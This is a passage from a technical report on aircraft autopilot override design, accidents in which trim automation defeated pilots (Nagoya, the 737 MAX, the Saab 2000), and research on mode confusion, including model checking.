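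|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 20 lb down | 20 lb up | 0 | 20 lb down | 0 |
| 5 seconds | 20 lb down | 10 lb up | 10 lb up | 10 lb down | 10 lb up |
| 10 seconds | 20 lb down | 0 | 20 lb up | 0 | 20 lb up |

If the pilot presses the disconnect button after ten seconds, nothing happens at first because the pilot's push balances the nose-up trim. When the pilot relaxes, the trim raises the nose. Suppose 40 pounds of column force adds 1 g of load. The 20 pounds of nose-up trim then adds half a g, which at 120 knots raises the nose by about 4.5 degrees per second. After three seconds, the nose is almost 14 degrees higher, although the pilot wanted to descend. If the pilot shoves the column forward in surprise, the aircraft may start to pitch up and down.

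If the pilot lets go while the system is still engaged, the servo has to switch quickly to applying 20 pounds of nose-down force. A strong, fast servo would limit the nose-up movement to a brief nudge, and the trim would unwind over the next ten seconds. A servo that can hold only 15 pounds would leave 5 pounds of unopposed force raising the nose until the trim caught up.

The FAA advises that automatic trim should not oppose a pilot's override if this would cause unacceptable motion when the autopilot disengages. Designers could meet this by freezing the trim whenever sensors detect the pilot's force on the column. In flight tests, pilots apply a force below the threshold for automatic disengagement and check what the trim does. If the autopilot has no automatic disengagement, they override it for an extended period, press the disconnect button and assess any jolt.

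The AAIB's *Report on the serious incident to Saab 2000, G-LGNO* (2016) describes how the airliner's commander pulled the nose up after a lightning strike near Shetland in 2014, believing that the strike had disconnected the autopilot. The autopilot was still engaged, with a target altitude of 2,000 feet, and it trimmed nose-down against his pull as the aircraft climbed past that altitude. According to Flight Safety Australia (2018), the pilots were at one point pulling with more than 80 pounds of force and had the column almost fully back.

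The pilots could not overpower the autopilot, because the trim had more effect than the elevator. The aircraft pitched 19 degrees nose-down and descended at up to 9,500 feet per minute. The autopilot disengaged because of a fault in an air data computer, and the aircraft began to climb after reaching 1,100 feet above the sea. Both pilots had also pressed the trim switches on their wheels. Pressing them disconnects the autopilot on the smaller Saab 340 but has no effect on the Saab 2000.

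The AAIB concluded that a disengagement threshold of about 25 pounds would have prevented the loss of control. Of the 22 airliner types it surveyed, only the Saab 2000 had all three of these features: the pilot can move the elevator without disengaging the autopilot, automatic trim can oppose the pilot, and the trim switches have no effect while the autopilot is on. Airbus and Fokker had redesigned autopilots that had these features after several incidents and the 1994 crash of an A300 at Nagoya. Automatic trim also worked against the pilots in the 737 MAX crashes, but a different system commanded it.

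SHK, the Swedish accident investigation authority, responded that the Saab was appropriately certified and behaved as designed, and that the commander had departed from standard procedures. If so, the case is a good argument against relying on certification and procedures alone. The AAIB asked the FAA to accept only autopilots that disengage when the pilot applies significant force and whose trim does not oppose the pilot. The 2016 edition of the circular, published a few months before the AAIB's report, accepts designs that never disengage under force.

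The Saab's operator now instructs the pilot flying to press the disconnect button even after the autopilot disengages automatically, and the other pilot to check that it is off. A lone pilot in a Caravan would have to do both.

### Steering through the system

Some autopilots let the pilot steer without disengaging them. The circular describes three ways of doing this, which feel similar in the pilot's hands but work differently.

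- **Control wheel steering:** The pilot moves the wheel as usual, and the autopilot's machinery moves the control surfaces to match. The pilot is in control of the flight path, although the system may still adjust the trim. Pitch and bank limits usually apply, typically 35 degrees of bank.
- **Touch control steering:** The pilot holds down a button that disconnects the servos from the controls and flies by hand. When the pilot releases the button, the servos reconnect and the autopilot resumes. The ATP's declutching button works this way.
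- **Supervisory override:** The pilot overpowers the servos by force, and the autopilot stays engaged. When the pilot lets go, it resumes flying in the modes that were selected before.

The differences matter most when the pilot lets go. Suppose the pilot pulls up to avoid the truck, sees that the aircraft is climbing and lets go of the controls. With supervisory override and the landing mode still selected, the system would steer the aircraft back towards the runway and the truck. On the ATP, releasing the button replaces the selected pitch mode with one that holds the current pitch attitude, so the aircraft would keep its nose up. After a pull that strong, a safe retrofit system should either disengage with a clear warning or begin a go-around, and it should return to the landing only if the pilot asks it to.

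The FAA also discourages designs in which the autopilot switches to control wheel steering just because someone pushes on the wheel. It makes an exception while the autopilot is capturing a new altitude or the approach path, in which case the autopilot should return to its earlier task when the pilot lets go. For take-off and landing, any lag in the aircraft's response must be acceptable, and the pilot must be able to overpower a runaway servo without a significant deviation in flight path.

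### Thrust, brakes and nosewheel

Airliners have separate disconnect buttons for the autopilot and autothrust. The rule requires that the crew be able to move the thrust levers without excessive force while autothrust is engaged, and the circular adds that one hand should be enough. Autothrust may stay engaged during the override, or it may disengage and alert the crew.

In a retrofit system, separate buttons for disengaging the flight controls and the engine control could surprise a pilot who is flying alone. Suppose the pilot presses the button on the wheel, pulls up and pushes the power lever forward. If the computer is still controlling the engine for a landing, the lever may slide back towards idle as soon as the pilot's hand moves to the flaps. The nose is high and the aircraft is slow, so losing power could lead to a stall. This is a good reason to have one button that disengages the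 whole system in flight, even though the pilot then has to manage the engine as well.

The circular is much less helpful for ground operations. It says manufacturers should assess unwanted autopilot or autothrust action while the aircraft is parked, in maintenance or taxiing, and suggests interlocks as one protection. But an interlock that disables the system on the ground won't work for a system that has to taxi the aircraft.

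Brakes are also harder to override than an elevator. A pilot can push or pull against an elevator servo, but pressing the brake pedals can only add braking. If the computer brakes too hard, the pilot has to disengage it, and the designer must decide what then happens to the brake pressure. Releasing it at once leaves the aircraft rolling freely at perhaps 60 knots until the pilot presses the pedals, while holding it could prolong the fault the pilot wanted to stop. A quick but gradual release, with a distinctive sound, might be the best compromise.

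On many light aircraft, the rudder pedals also steer the nosewheel, so a pilot who pushes against the rudder servo during the landing roll is pushing against the steering as well. If the servo suddenly disengages, the pilot's push could make the aircraft swerve, much as the captain's pull upset the MD-11. The rule defines a transient in terms of the flight path. For an added system, the definition would also need to cover the path along the runway, where a small swerve can put a wheel on the grass.

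### A tablet with nothing to push against

The 25-pound figure assumes a column or wheel. The FAA notes that the forces for a sidestick may be different, and a tablet has no such force. A designer can require a long press or a second tap to filter out accidental touches in turbulence, but either one slows the pilot down. The computer also cannot distinguish an urgent command from a casual one.

A tablet is also a poor place for the disconnect button. The pilot cannot find an on-screen button by feel, and it may disappear if the display freezes. The rule allows the button to be on an "equivalent" of the control wheel, but the sensible equivalent would be a physical switch near the pilot's hand, wired separately from the screen.

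Entering a lower altitude on the tablet is safer in one respect than using the control wheel. The servo and the trim both work towards the new altitude, so no hidden force builds up that could make the aircraft lurch when the pilot stops touching the screen.

A pilot can use a tablet to redirect the system only while the system is working properly. If the computer has the wrong altitude or its software has stopped responding, the new command goes to the same faulty computer. If an aircraft had only tablets and no control cables, switching the system off would leave the pilot with no way to fly. The aircraft would need an independent backup computer and a separate switch to transfer control to the backup.

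## Accidents in which the pilot's override failed

On most airliners, the elevator is hinged to the back edge of a larger surface, the horizontal stabiliser. A motor trims the aircraft by tilting the whole stabiliser rather than a small tab. The stabiliser moves slowly but has a greater effect than the elevator, so a pilot can overpower an automatic system at the elevator and still lose control of the aircraft. This happened to an Airbus A310 over Moscow in 1991, an A300 at Nagoya in 1994, and two Boeing 737 MAXs in 2018 and 2019.

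### Moscow, 1991

On 11 February 1991, an A310 of the East German airline Interflug was approaching Moscow on autopilot. As it passed about 1,550 feet, a controller told the crew to go around. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) on the Nagoya crash, by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, summarises the German investigators' findings.

The crew set a target altitude of 2,260 feet and selected go-around mode at 1,275 feet. The autopilot raised the nose and the autothrust added power. The aircraft was light, so it climbed steeply, and the pilot pushed the column forward to make the climb shallower.

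A push that hard would have disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but no amount of force would disconnect it in go-around mode. The pilot's push moved the elevator to 14 degrees nose-down, while the autopilot moved the stabiliser to 12 degrees nose-up to keep the aircraft climbing.

At about 1,500 feet, the autopilot automatically changed modes to prepare to level off. In the new mode, force on the column did disconnect the autopilot. The pilot was still pushing, so it disconnected with the stabiliser far out of trim and the engines at high power.

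The nose rose to 88 degrees and the speed fell to 30 knots. The aircraft stalled at about 4,300 feet, dropped below 1,500 feet and climbed again. It repeated this cycle, stalling four times in all, and the last climb peaked at 11,755 feet. After the crew reduced thrust in the fourth descent and unintentionally operated the electric trim, they regained control, and nobody was hurt.

Once the autopilot was off, the pilots' trim switches should have worked, and several seconds of nose-down trim might have ended the emergency much earlier. But the crew believed the autopilot was still engaged, so they had little reason to think they now had to trim the aircraft themselves.

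### Nagoya, 1994

China Airlines flight 140, an A300-600, was approaching Nagoya on the night of 26 April 1994, with the first officer flying by hand. The lever that commands a go-around sits just below the knob of the thrust lever, and pilots operate it with the same finger movement they use to reduce thrust. The first officer triggered it by accident. The aircraft hit the ground 100 seconds later, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

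| Time | What the crew did | What the automation and aircraft did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The first officer triggered the go-around lever at about 1,070 feet | Thrust increased, and the flight director changed to go-around mode |
| 13 seconds | One of the pilots engaged both autopilots while the first officer was pushing the column | The autopilots engaged in go-around mode |
| 15 to 31 seconds | The first officer kept pushing and tried his trim switch | The stabiliser moved from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit |
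| 44 seconds | The first officer disconnected the autopilots at about 700 feet | The stabiliser stayed at 12.3 degrees |
| 52 seconds | The first officer was still pushing as the speed fell to 127 knots | A stall protection function added thrust, which raised the nose |
| 58 seconds | The captain took over and pushed the column fully forward | The aircraft stopped descending and began to climb |
| 66 seconds | The captain gave up the landing and added thrust | The nose passed 21 degrees and kept rising |
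| 80 seconds | The captain was still pushing | The nose passed 50 degrees, and the stall warning sounded |

When the first officer pushed with about 20 kilograms of force, a device called a torque limiter disconnected the autopilot's motor from the elevator, giving him control of it. The torque limiter did not affect the stabiliser, which the autopilot continued to move. The stabiliser and elevator together have about three times the area of the elevator alone.

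At first the push seemed to work. The first officer also reduced thrust, and the aircraft descended towards the correct path while the stabiliser's movement opposed his push. By the time the nose began to rise again, he had used much of the elevator's travel.

The cockpit recorder picked up the sound of the trim switch three times while the autopilots were on. The switch did nothing, because the A300 disabled it whenever an autopilot was flying. The captain twice pointed out that the aircraft was in go-around mode, but the crew failed to leave it. The pilot had to select another mode before the button for landing mode would work.

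Disconnecting the autopilots let the crew use their trim switches again, but it did not return the stabiliser to its earlier position. The captain used the switch only intermittently after taking over, and the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that he was unaware of the stabiliser's position. The A300's engines hang below the wings, so adding thrust pushes the nose up. The stall protection and the captain's attempt to go around both added thrust, which raised the nose further.

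Nothing in the cockpit drew attention to the stabiliser. A sound called the whooler warned of stabiliser movement when pilots held their trim switches, but not when the autopilot was trimming. Airbus had originally designed it to sound in both cases, but removed it from autopilot flight altogether after Britain's Civil Aviation Authority asked the company to reduce excessive warnings during automatic landings. The only remaining signs of autopilot trimming were two position indicators and two nearly silent trim wheels, all beside the pilots' knees in a dark cockpit.

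The manual described the override as protection against a malfunctioning autopilot but warned pilots not to work against the autopilot in go-around mode, so a pilot who suspected a fault could read it as both permitting and forbidding an override. The investigators suggest that the captain may have confused this override with the supervisory override, which the A300 allowed while the autopilot was capturing the approach path, or may have been relying on his experience of the Boeing 747.

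### What Airbus knew before Nagoya

An earlier warning came before Moscow, in 1985, when an A300-600 levelled off at its selected altitude during an approach. The crew, apparently believing the autopilot was off, kept pushing the control column, and the nose eventually rose to 24 degrees. Airbus responded with a modification, approved in 1988, that disconnected the autopilot when a pilot applied 15 kilograms (33 pounds) of force to the column. The modification did not apply in go-around mode or during the last part of an automatic landing.

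In January 1989, the captain of an A300 approaching Helsinki accidentally triggered the go-around lever, putting the aircraft in the same mode as in the Moscow incident. He pushed against the climb, partly to spare the passengers an unpleasant pull-up. The nose reached 35.5 degrees and the speed fell to 94 knots before the crew recovered by turning the trim wheel by hand.

According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a review of the lessons from Nagoya, the design was based on the assumption that crews would not make prolonged control inputs with the autopilot engaged. Three crews had made such inputs by early 1991.

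In June 1993, Airbus issued a service bulletin telling airlines about a modification that extended the 33-pound disconnect to go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus classed the bulletin as "recommended", not "mandatory", and China Airlines decided to modify its flight control computers when they next went for repair. The airline had sent eight for repair in 1992, so it may have expected a short wait. But none went for repair between the bulletin and the crash, and the accident aircraft never received the modification.

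The Japanese investigators concluded that the modification would have prevented the out-of-trim condition. Their conclusion is convincing, since the first officer was pushing hard well above 400 feet. They criticised Airbus for taking three to four years to respond to the incidents and for not explaining them well enough to airlines, and the French authorities for not making the change compulsory sooner. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A310 and A300-600 Series Airplanes* (1998) put the cost of installing the modification at $60 per aircraft, which covered one hour of labour, with the parts supplied free.

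The French and American authorities made the autopilot modification mandatory within months of the crash. It did not cover flight below 400 feet, where Airbus argued that pilots would need only small inputs. The NTSB (1994) objected that the stabiliser would still have time to reach its limit before landing. The FAA later required a further autopilot modification, with a deadline of October 1999 for most aircraft, and tests of the disconnect function every 18 months. After that modification, airlines could remove the warning about overrides from the flight manual, which implies that it also covered flight below 400 feet.

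The NTSB also compared the Airbus design with those of Boeing and Douglas. It found that the Boeing and Douglas autopilots disconnected in several ways, at any altitude and in any mode. The protections it listed included switches that cut off electric trim when the pilot moves the column against it. The 737 had such switches, but Boeing later added a function that bypassed them.

### The 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

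The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), they made the control column too easy to pull back as the wing neared a stall. Boeing added software called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser to push the nose down in this situation. Boeing said its purpose was "to enhance the pitch stability" of the aircraft, according to The Independent. MCAS used the motor that already moved the 737's stabiliser.

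The original MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. It started when the angle of attack passed a threshold, and it relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors. It moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees per second for up to 9.3 seconds, or 2.5 degrees. A pilot could interrupt it with the trim switch on the wheel. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again if the sensor still showed a high angle. With a sensor stuck at a high reading, this cycle could repeat indefinitely.

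Pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS. On earlier 737s, pulling back triggered a cut-out that stopped nose-down trim. MCAS had to work in manoeuvres where the pilot was already pulling, so Boeing had it bypass the cut-out, which would otherwise have stopped it. The pilot's pull still raised the elevator, but the stabiliser kept moving in the nose-down direction.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain trimmed it back up more than 20 times over several minutes, then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were shorter. The stabiliser moved further nose-down with each cycle,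 until neither pilot could hold the nose up. All 189 people on board died.

*Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's accident investigation agency, KNKT, says the aircraft had similar problems on its previous flight. That crew switched off the electric trim and flew on to Jakarta, but their defect report was incomplete and the fault remained.

The switches the previous crew used, on the console between the pilots, cut power to the stabiliser motor. This stops MCAS but also disables the trim switches on both control wheels. The pilots then have to turn a trim wheel by hand, which is slow and can take great force at high speed.

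Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 partly because of this limitation. Data that Ethiopia's investigators published a month later show the stabiliser at 4.6 units of trim (a unit is roughly one degree) when MCAS first activated. MCAS moved it to 2.1, the pilots brought it back only to 2.4, and MCAS then moved it to 0.4. The pilots trimmed it back up to 2.3 and switched off the stabiliser's motor, so the next MCAS command had no effect.

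The aircraft was still badly out of trim, with the engines at take-off thrust. As the speed rose, the crew found they could not turn the wheel. About two and a half minutes later, the stabiliser moved again in response to two brief presses of a trim switch, so the crew must have restored the power. Five seconds after the second press, MCAS moved the stabiliser down to 1.0. The aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

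Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to an unwanted MCAS activation in about four seconds. In that time the stabiliser, moving at 0.27 degrees per second, would move 1.1 degrees, less than half the movement of a full activation. Boeing expected the pilots to counter the movement with trim and, if it continued, to follow the existing checklist for uncontrolled stabiliser movement. Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed. According to Euronews (2019), the Indonesian report found that nobody had told pilots how to respond quickly when MCAS malfunctioned.

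The NTSB said in 2019 that the pilots' responses did not match Boeing's assumptions, and it urged the FAA to require better ways of checking such assumptions. According to its report, quoted by Aerospace America, the combination of alerts did not prompt the pilots to carry out the correct procedure immediately. Boeing had not tested how pilots would react to MCAS when those alerts went off together. A pilot who knows only that the column is shaking and the airspeed readings disagree has several plausible problems to work on before the trim.

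The four-second figure is also somewhat misleading because responding quickly was not enough. The Lion Air captain repeatedly responded by trimming back, but this reset MCAS and allowed it to activate again. A pilot also had to cut power to the trim motor before the aircraft was too far out of trim to recover by hand.

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020 with new software. MCAS now compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and switches itself off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the column alone. Boeing also added a warning that appears when the sensor readings differ, and pilots had to train in a simulator. The new limits on MCAS are probably the most important change, because they make the pilot's instinctive response work even if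 the rest of the design fails.

### Why the elevator lost

In all these cases, the pilot commanded the elevator while the automation commanded the stabiliser. The elevator can reach its limit before it offsets the stabiliser. Suppose that one degree of stabiliser has the same effect as two degrees of elevator, and that the elevator can move 15 degrees nose-down. Full nose-down elevator can then offset only 7.5 degrees of nose-up stabiliser. The ratio is illustrative, but the 15-degree limit is close to the A310's.

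At Nagoya, the autopilot moved the stabiliser by seven degrees. On these figures, the pilot needs 14 degrees of elevator to cancel that, which leaves one degree for everything else. If the engines push the nose up as much as three degrees of elevator would, the pilot is two degrees short even with the column fully forward. Until the elevator reaches its limit, the aircraft may seem to be under control, except that the column is oddly heavy or far from its usual position.

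Disengaging the automation may not be enough. It stops the stabiliser from moving further, but the pilot still needs time and a working trim control to move it back. The Nagoya crew disconnected the autopilots 56 seconds before impact, which would probably have been enough time if they had known what was wrong.

Making the autopilot disconnect when a pilot applies force to the controls does not completely remove the danger. In September 1994, five months after Nagoya, an A310 approaching Paris pitched up to about 60 degrees and stalled, and the crew recovered at 830 feet. The autopilot was off, so a force-triggered disconnect would have had no effect. According to French investigators, a pilot had used his trim switch to trim the aircraft nose-up while pushing the column forward, and the engines had then gone to high power.

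### How far the comparison holds for added systems

Boeing's MCAS sent new commands to the 737's existing trim motor and bypassed the cut-out that, on earlier 737s, stopped the trim when the pilot moved the control column against it. A retrofit autonomy system also sends new commands through existing controls. On Merlin's Caravan, a pilot who overpowers the elevator servo may still have to counteract the trim servo. Freezing the trim when the pilot applies force would give much the same protection as the earlier 737s' cut-out.

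Bad trim is easier to overcome on a Caravan, which trims with tabs on the elevator instead of moving the stabiliser. A badly set tab makes the elevator heavy but does not use up its travel, so a pilot who is strong enough can still move it all the way. Even two people pulling may not be strong enough, however, as the Saab 2000 accident over Shetland showed. Many large jets have moving stabilisers, so makers that take their systems from the Caravan to larger aircraft, as Reliable has studied doing, may face the original stabiliser problem.

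The comparison with MCAS is weaker on what pilots know. The MAX crews could not select MCAS, had no display showing that it was active, and could turn it off only by giving up their own electric trim. A safety pilot knows about the added system and should have a button that disengages it. The Airbus cases are closer, because those pilots knew about the autopilot and had a working disconnect button. But the Interflug crew did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged, and the Nagoya crew pressed the button after the stabiliser had already reached 12.3 degrees. These accidents suggest that telling the pilot about the system, though necessary, is far from enough to prevent this kind of failure.

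MCAS also differed from an autopilot in that it acted only while a human was flying. When a pilot disengages an added system, no such function should keep running. But if Reliable's system also served as a backup safety pilot, and that protection stayed active during manual flight, it would resemble MCAS more than an autopilot, and a false sensor reading could make it counteract a pilot who was flying correctly. The pilot would need to see when it was acting and be able to stop it without losing the use of the trim.

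Makers of retrofit systems will also have to assume some response time for the safety pilot. An assumed four seconds was too optimistic for airline crews who were already flying by hand when MCAS activated. A safety pilot may not have touched the controls for hours, so makers should measure response time under those conditions, with every alarm the fault would set off.

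## What mode confusion is and how it is detected

Mode confusion occurs when a pilot believes the system is in one mode but it is in another. For example, the Interflug crew believed the autopilot was still engaged after it had disconnected over Moscow. A mode error is an action that would be right in the mode the pilot has in mind but is wrong in the actual mode. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) defines an automation surprise as an automated system behaving differently from what its operator expects.

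Being wrong about the mode and being surprised by the automation do not always occur together. A pilot can be wrong for an hour without being surprised if the active mode and the one the pilot believes is active would hold the same altitude. Even a pilot who knows the mode can be surprised by what it does.

Psychologists first studied mode errors in devices such as word processors, which did nothing until someone pressed a key. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argue that an account based on such devices is too narrow for aircraft. Cockpit automation can run for long stretches without input, so a confused pilot can also go wrong by doing nothing. They define mode awareness as the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next. It matters especially when the automation can fly from take-off through landing, because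 a wrong setting may have no visible effect until much later in the flight.

### How the pilot and the system come to disagree

The simplest cause of mode confusion is selecting the wrong mode. The first officer at Nagoya did this when he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, and the FAA notes that pilots have confused the speed and heading knobs on the autopilot's panel. Pilots also sometimes enter a new target but forget to engage a mode that will fly to it. Sarter and Woods contrast this with talking to a human colleague, who would understand the new target as an instruction.

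The system can also change mode by itself. An autopilot switches from climbing to levelling off as the aircraft approaches the selected altitude. If the pilot of a Boeing 737-300 selects too steep a climb in vertical speed mode, the system switches to another climb mode to keep the speed safe. These changes are useful, but the pilot has to foresee or notice them.

A third cause is that the same input has different effects in different modes. Sarter and Woods describe an airliner on which pilots enter either a vertical speed or a descent angle through the same display, which shows 2,500 feet per minute and 2.5 degrees almost identically. At 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent loses about 620 feet per minute, so a pilot who wanted that angle but was in vertical speed mode could descend about four times as fast as intended.

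Several of these causes can combine. Before an Airbus A320 crashed at Bangalore in 1990, its pilot selected a lower altitude. This normally just changes the target, but the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target and had already begun to level off, so the selection engaged a mode called open descent. This mode reduced the engines to idle and did not apply the altitude limits in the programmed route. The aircraft could then hold its speed only by descending steeply. Sarter and Woods report that the crew discovered what had happened 10 seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to help, and infer that the pilot did not know how close the aircraft was to its previous target.

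### Twenty pilots in a 737 simulator

Sarter and Woods tested 20 airline pilots in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in airline service and averaged about 1,000 hours in cockpits with electronic displays. The other six were finishing their training on it. Each pilot flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, while an instructor played both the second pilot and air traffic control. The researchers designed the flight around situations that earlier surveys and observations had suggested would cause trouble, and they asked the pilots questions during quiet periods.

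Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The pilots did much worse when they had to predict the automation's behaviour or interrupt it.

| Task or question | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abort a take-off at 40 knots | 16 did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Predict the two main mode indications during take-off | 15 missed at least one |
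| State the altitude at which go-around mode becomes available | 15 did not know it |
| Leave approach mode after it has locked on to the landing path | 7 knew no method, and another 7 included at least one that would not work |
| Explain how the system holds speed in one type of programmed descent | 11 could not |

An aborted take-off shows why the mode matters. Below 64 knots, the 737's autothrottle drives the throttles towards take-off thrust, so if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they move forward again. Above 64 knots, the autothrottle enters a hold mode and the throttles stay where the pilot puts them. Only four pilots immediately said they would disconnect the autothrottle, and one of them thought doing so was simply standard procedure.

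At about 3,000 feet, the researchers also switched off the simulated glideslope signal, the radio beam that marks the descent path to the runway. The guidance bars and the glideslope indication disappeared from the main attitude display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking directly at the display.

The six trainees and 14 experienced pilots performed about equally well on most of the tasks, but experience helped prevent some errors. The trainees forgot to engage a mode nine times in total, whereas the experienced pilots forgot only twice. However, five of the experienced pilots engaged approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend.

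These figures are not error rates for everyday flying, because the scenario deliberately concentrated on difficult situations and some results reflect only what pilots said they would do. During a real aborted take-off, a pilot with a hand on the throttles might feel them moving forward and hold them back, as two participants said they would. The study is more convincing on what pilots know, and it suggests that they may be unaware of gaps in their knowledge. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

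Later evidence broadly agrees. Rushby describes a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. The study documented five cases of aircraft deviating from their assigned altitude, so mode confusion also occurs when two pilots can check each other. In a 2012 survey cited by NTSB investigator William Bramble, 60 percent of pilots said they had not felt comfortable with their understanding of the automation until they had flown the line for about three months. They attributed about 42 percent of their learning to line experience, according to AeroSafety World, the magazine of the Flight Safety Foundation.

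### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, none of the three pilots in the cockpit had noticed that the autothrottle was no longer controlling the speed.

The pilot flying was an experienced captain still training on the 777, and the pilot monitoring was on his first flight as an instructor. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) reports that the aircraft was 450 feet too high about five nautical miles from the runway, and that the trainee set 3,000 feet as the target altitude in case of a go-around. Less than a minute later, he selected a mode called flight level change to descend faster.

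This mode flies the aircraft towards the selected altitude. Earlier in the approach, it had been active during a descent because the selected altitude was below the aircraft. Now the selected altitude was above it, so the nose rose and the autothrottle added power. The trainee disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and lowered the nose. Moving the levers put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode that leaves the levers where the pilot puts them. The display showed the change, but nobody saw it.

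At 500 feet, the aircraft was only slightly high, and its speed was exactly the target of 137 knots. But the speed was still falling, because the engines were at 24 percent of their maximum fan speed instead of the required 56 percent or so. Cox calculates in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that 28 seconds passed between the speed dropping below the target and a pilot advancing the throttles. By then, the aircraft could not climb away in time.

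The trainee believed the autothrottle was "always working". The 777 normally re-engages the autothrottle if the speed falls too low, but not in HOLD mode. Cox, who investigated the accident for the NTSB, found that many other 777 pilots did not know about this exception. One instructor had encountered it and taught it to his students, including the trainee on flight 214. The trainee's lapse may be what Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge, facts that a pilot has learned but does not apply when they matter.

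Turning off both pilots' flight directors at once could have saved the aircraft, because it would have returned the autothrottle to the mode that maintains speed. *Operational Factors*, an NTSB presentation to the board, shows that the crew turned off each flight director but never had both off at the same time. A pilot who does not know about this reset could restore speed control by accident, or narrowly miss doing so.

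Investigators found no failure in the autothrottle, according to Reuters' *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash* (2014). The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the crew's handling of the descent, speed and go-around, and listed the automation's complexity and poor documentation as contributing factors. Asiana put more weight on the design, arguing that the autothrottle should have maintained a safe speed even in HOLD, according to KQED.

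Both explanations have merit. The crew had less reason to check the speed because they believed the autothrottle was controlling it, and a heavy workload and fatigue made checking less likely. Bramble told a conference that the instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed and the trainee at least 24. But the day was clear, the lights beside the runway showed that the aircraft was too low, and the thrust levers had been at idle for over a minute. Cox notes that the crew could have landed safely by restoring normal approach thrust at 500 feet, without understanding why the autothrottle had stopped.

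### Finding disagreements by computer

Accidents and simulator trials reveal only the combinations of events that occur in them. Model checking uses a computer to examine every combination in a simplified description of a system. Rushby's example comes from one of the altitude deviations in the NASA study.

The crew was climbing to 5,000 feet with altitude capture armed, which should have made the autopilot level off there. Soon after passing 4,000 feet, the autopilot began levelling off, which disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the vertical speed wheel. Earlier in the climb, this would only have changed the rate of climb, but now it also cancelled the levelling-off, and no mode was still armed to restart it. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

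Rushby's search for such cases has four steps.

1. **Describe the machine.** The analyst lists its relevant states and the events that move it from one to another. Here, the machine has four pitch modes (vertical speed, airspeed, altitude capture and altitude hold), and capture is either armed or not. The events are the pilot's selections, the aircraft nearing the target altitude and the aircraft reaching it.
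2. **Describe the pilot's belief.** This is a simpler machine with two states, in which the pilot either expects the aircraft to level off or does not. The expectation begins when the pilot arms capture and ends when the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot disarms capture. Nearing the altitude has no effect on it.
3. **Define agreement.** The machine will level off if capture is armed or if it is already in altitude capture mode. The pilot should expect it to level off in exactly those cases.
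4. **Run both together.** A program applies every event in every state it can reach, and stops when the two descriptions disagree.

The program found the following sequence in a quarter of a second.

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Will it level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
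| Aircraft nears the altitude | Altitude capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |

With four pitch modes, two capture settings and two beliefs, there are at most 16 combinations, so a person could do this search on paper. Real systems have many more, but according to Rushby, similar tools routinely examine tens of millions of states in other fields.

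Analysts can also use the search to test repairs. Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, and her colleagues list about 15 design features that tend to cause mode errors, and analysts can check a formal description of a system against this list. One is an indirect mode change, which occurs without an explicit command from the operator. Leveson and Everett Palmer used the list to find the altitude-capture problem by hand, and proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its target.

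When Rushby ran the repaired design through the program, it found a new disagreement. Selecting altitude hold during the climb now disarmed capture, although the pilot would still expect the aircraft to level off at the target. After he fixed this, the program found that if the pilot pressed the capture button again to cancel capture once the aircraft had begun to level off, the aircraft would continue levelling off. Rushby changed the design so that the button had no effect during that phase, and the program found no more disagreements. However, the model only shows that the pilot's expectation would be correct, and ignoring a pilot's command may cause other problems.

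The same approach can test a display. Rushby cites Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, who described an autopilot that made it impossible for the pilot to predict the effects of certain actions. This suggests that a display is adequate only if the pilot can use it, together with training, to predict every important consequence of the next action. A display fails if two states look the same on it but the same button would make the aircraft level off in one and keep climbing in the other.

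### What the search misses

The MD-88's display changed when the aircraft began to level off, so a pilot could in principle have distinguished the two states, but the captain had a tenth of a second to notice. Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot who checks a light before every action, and found no harmful disagreements in the repaired design. In the model, the check takes no time and the pilot never skips it. Rushby acknowledges that the method does not cover heavy demands on attention or difficulty remembering how the system works.

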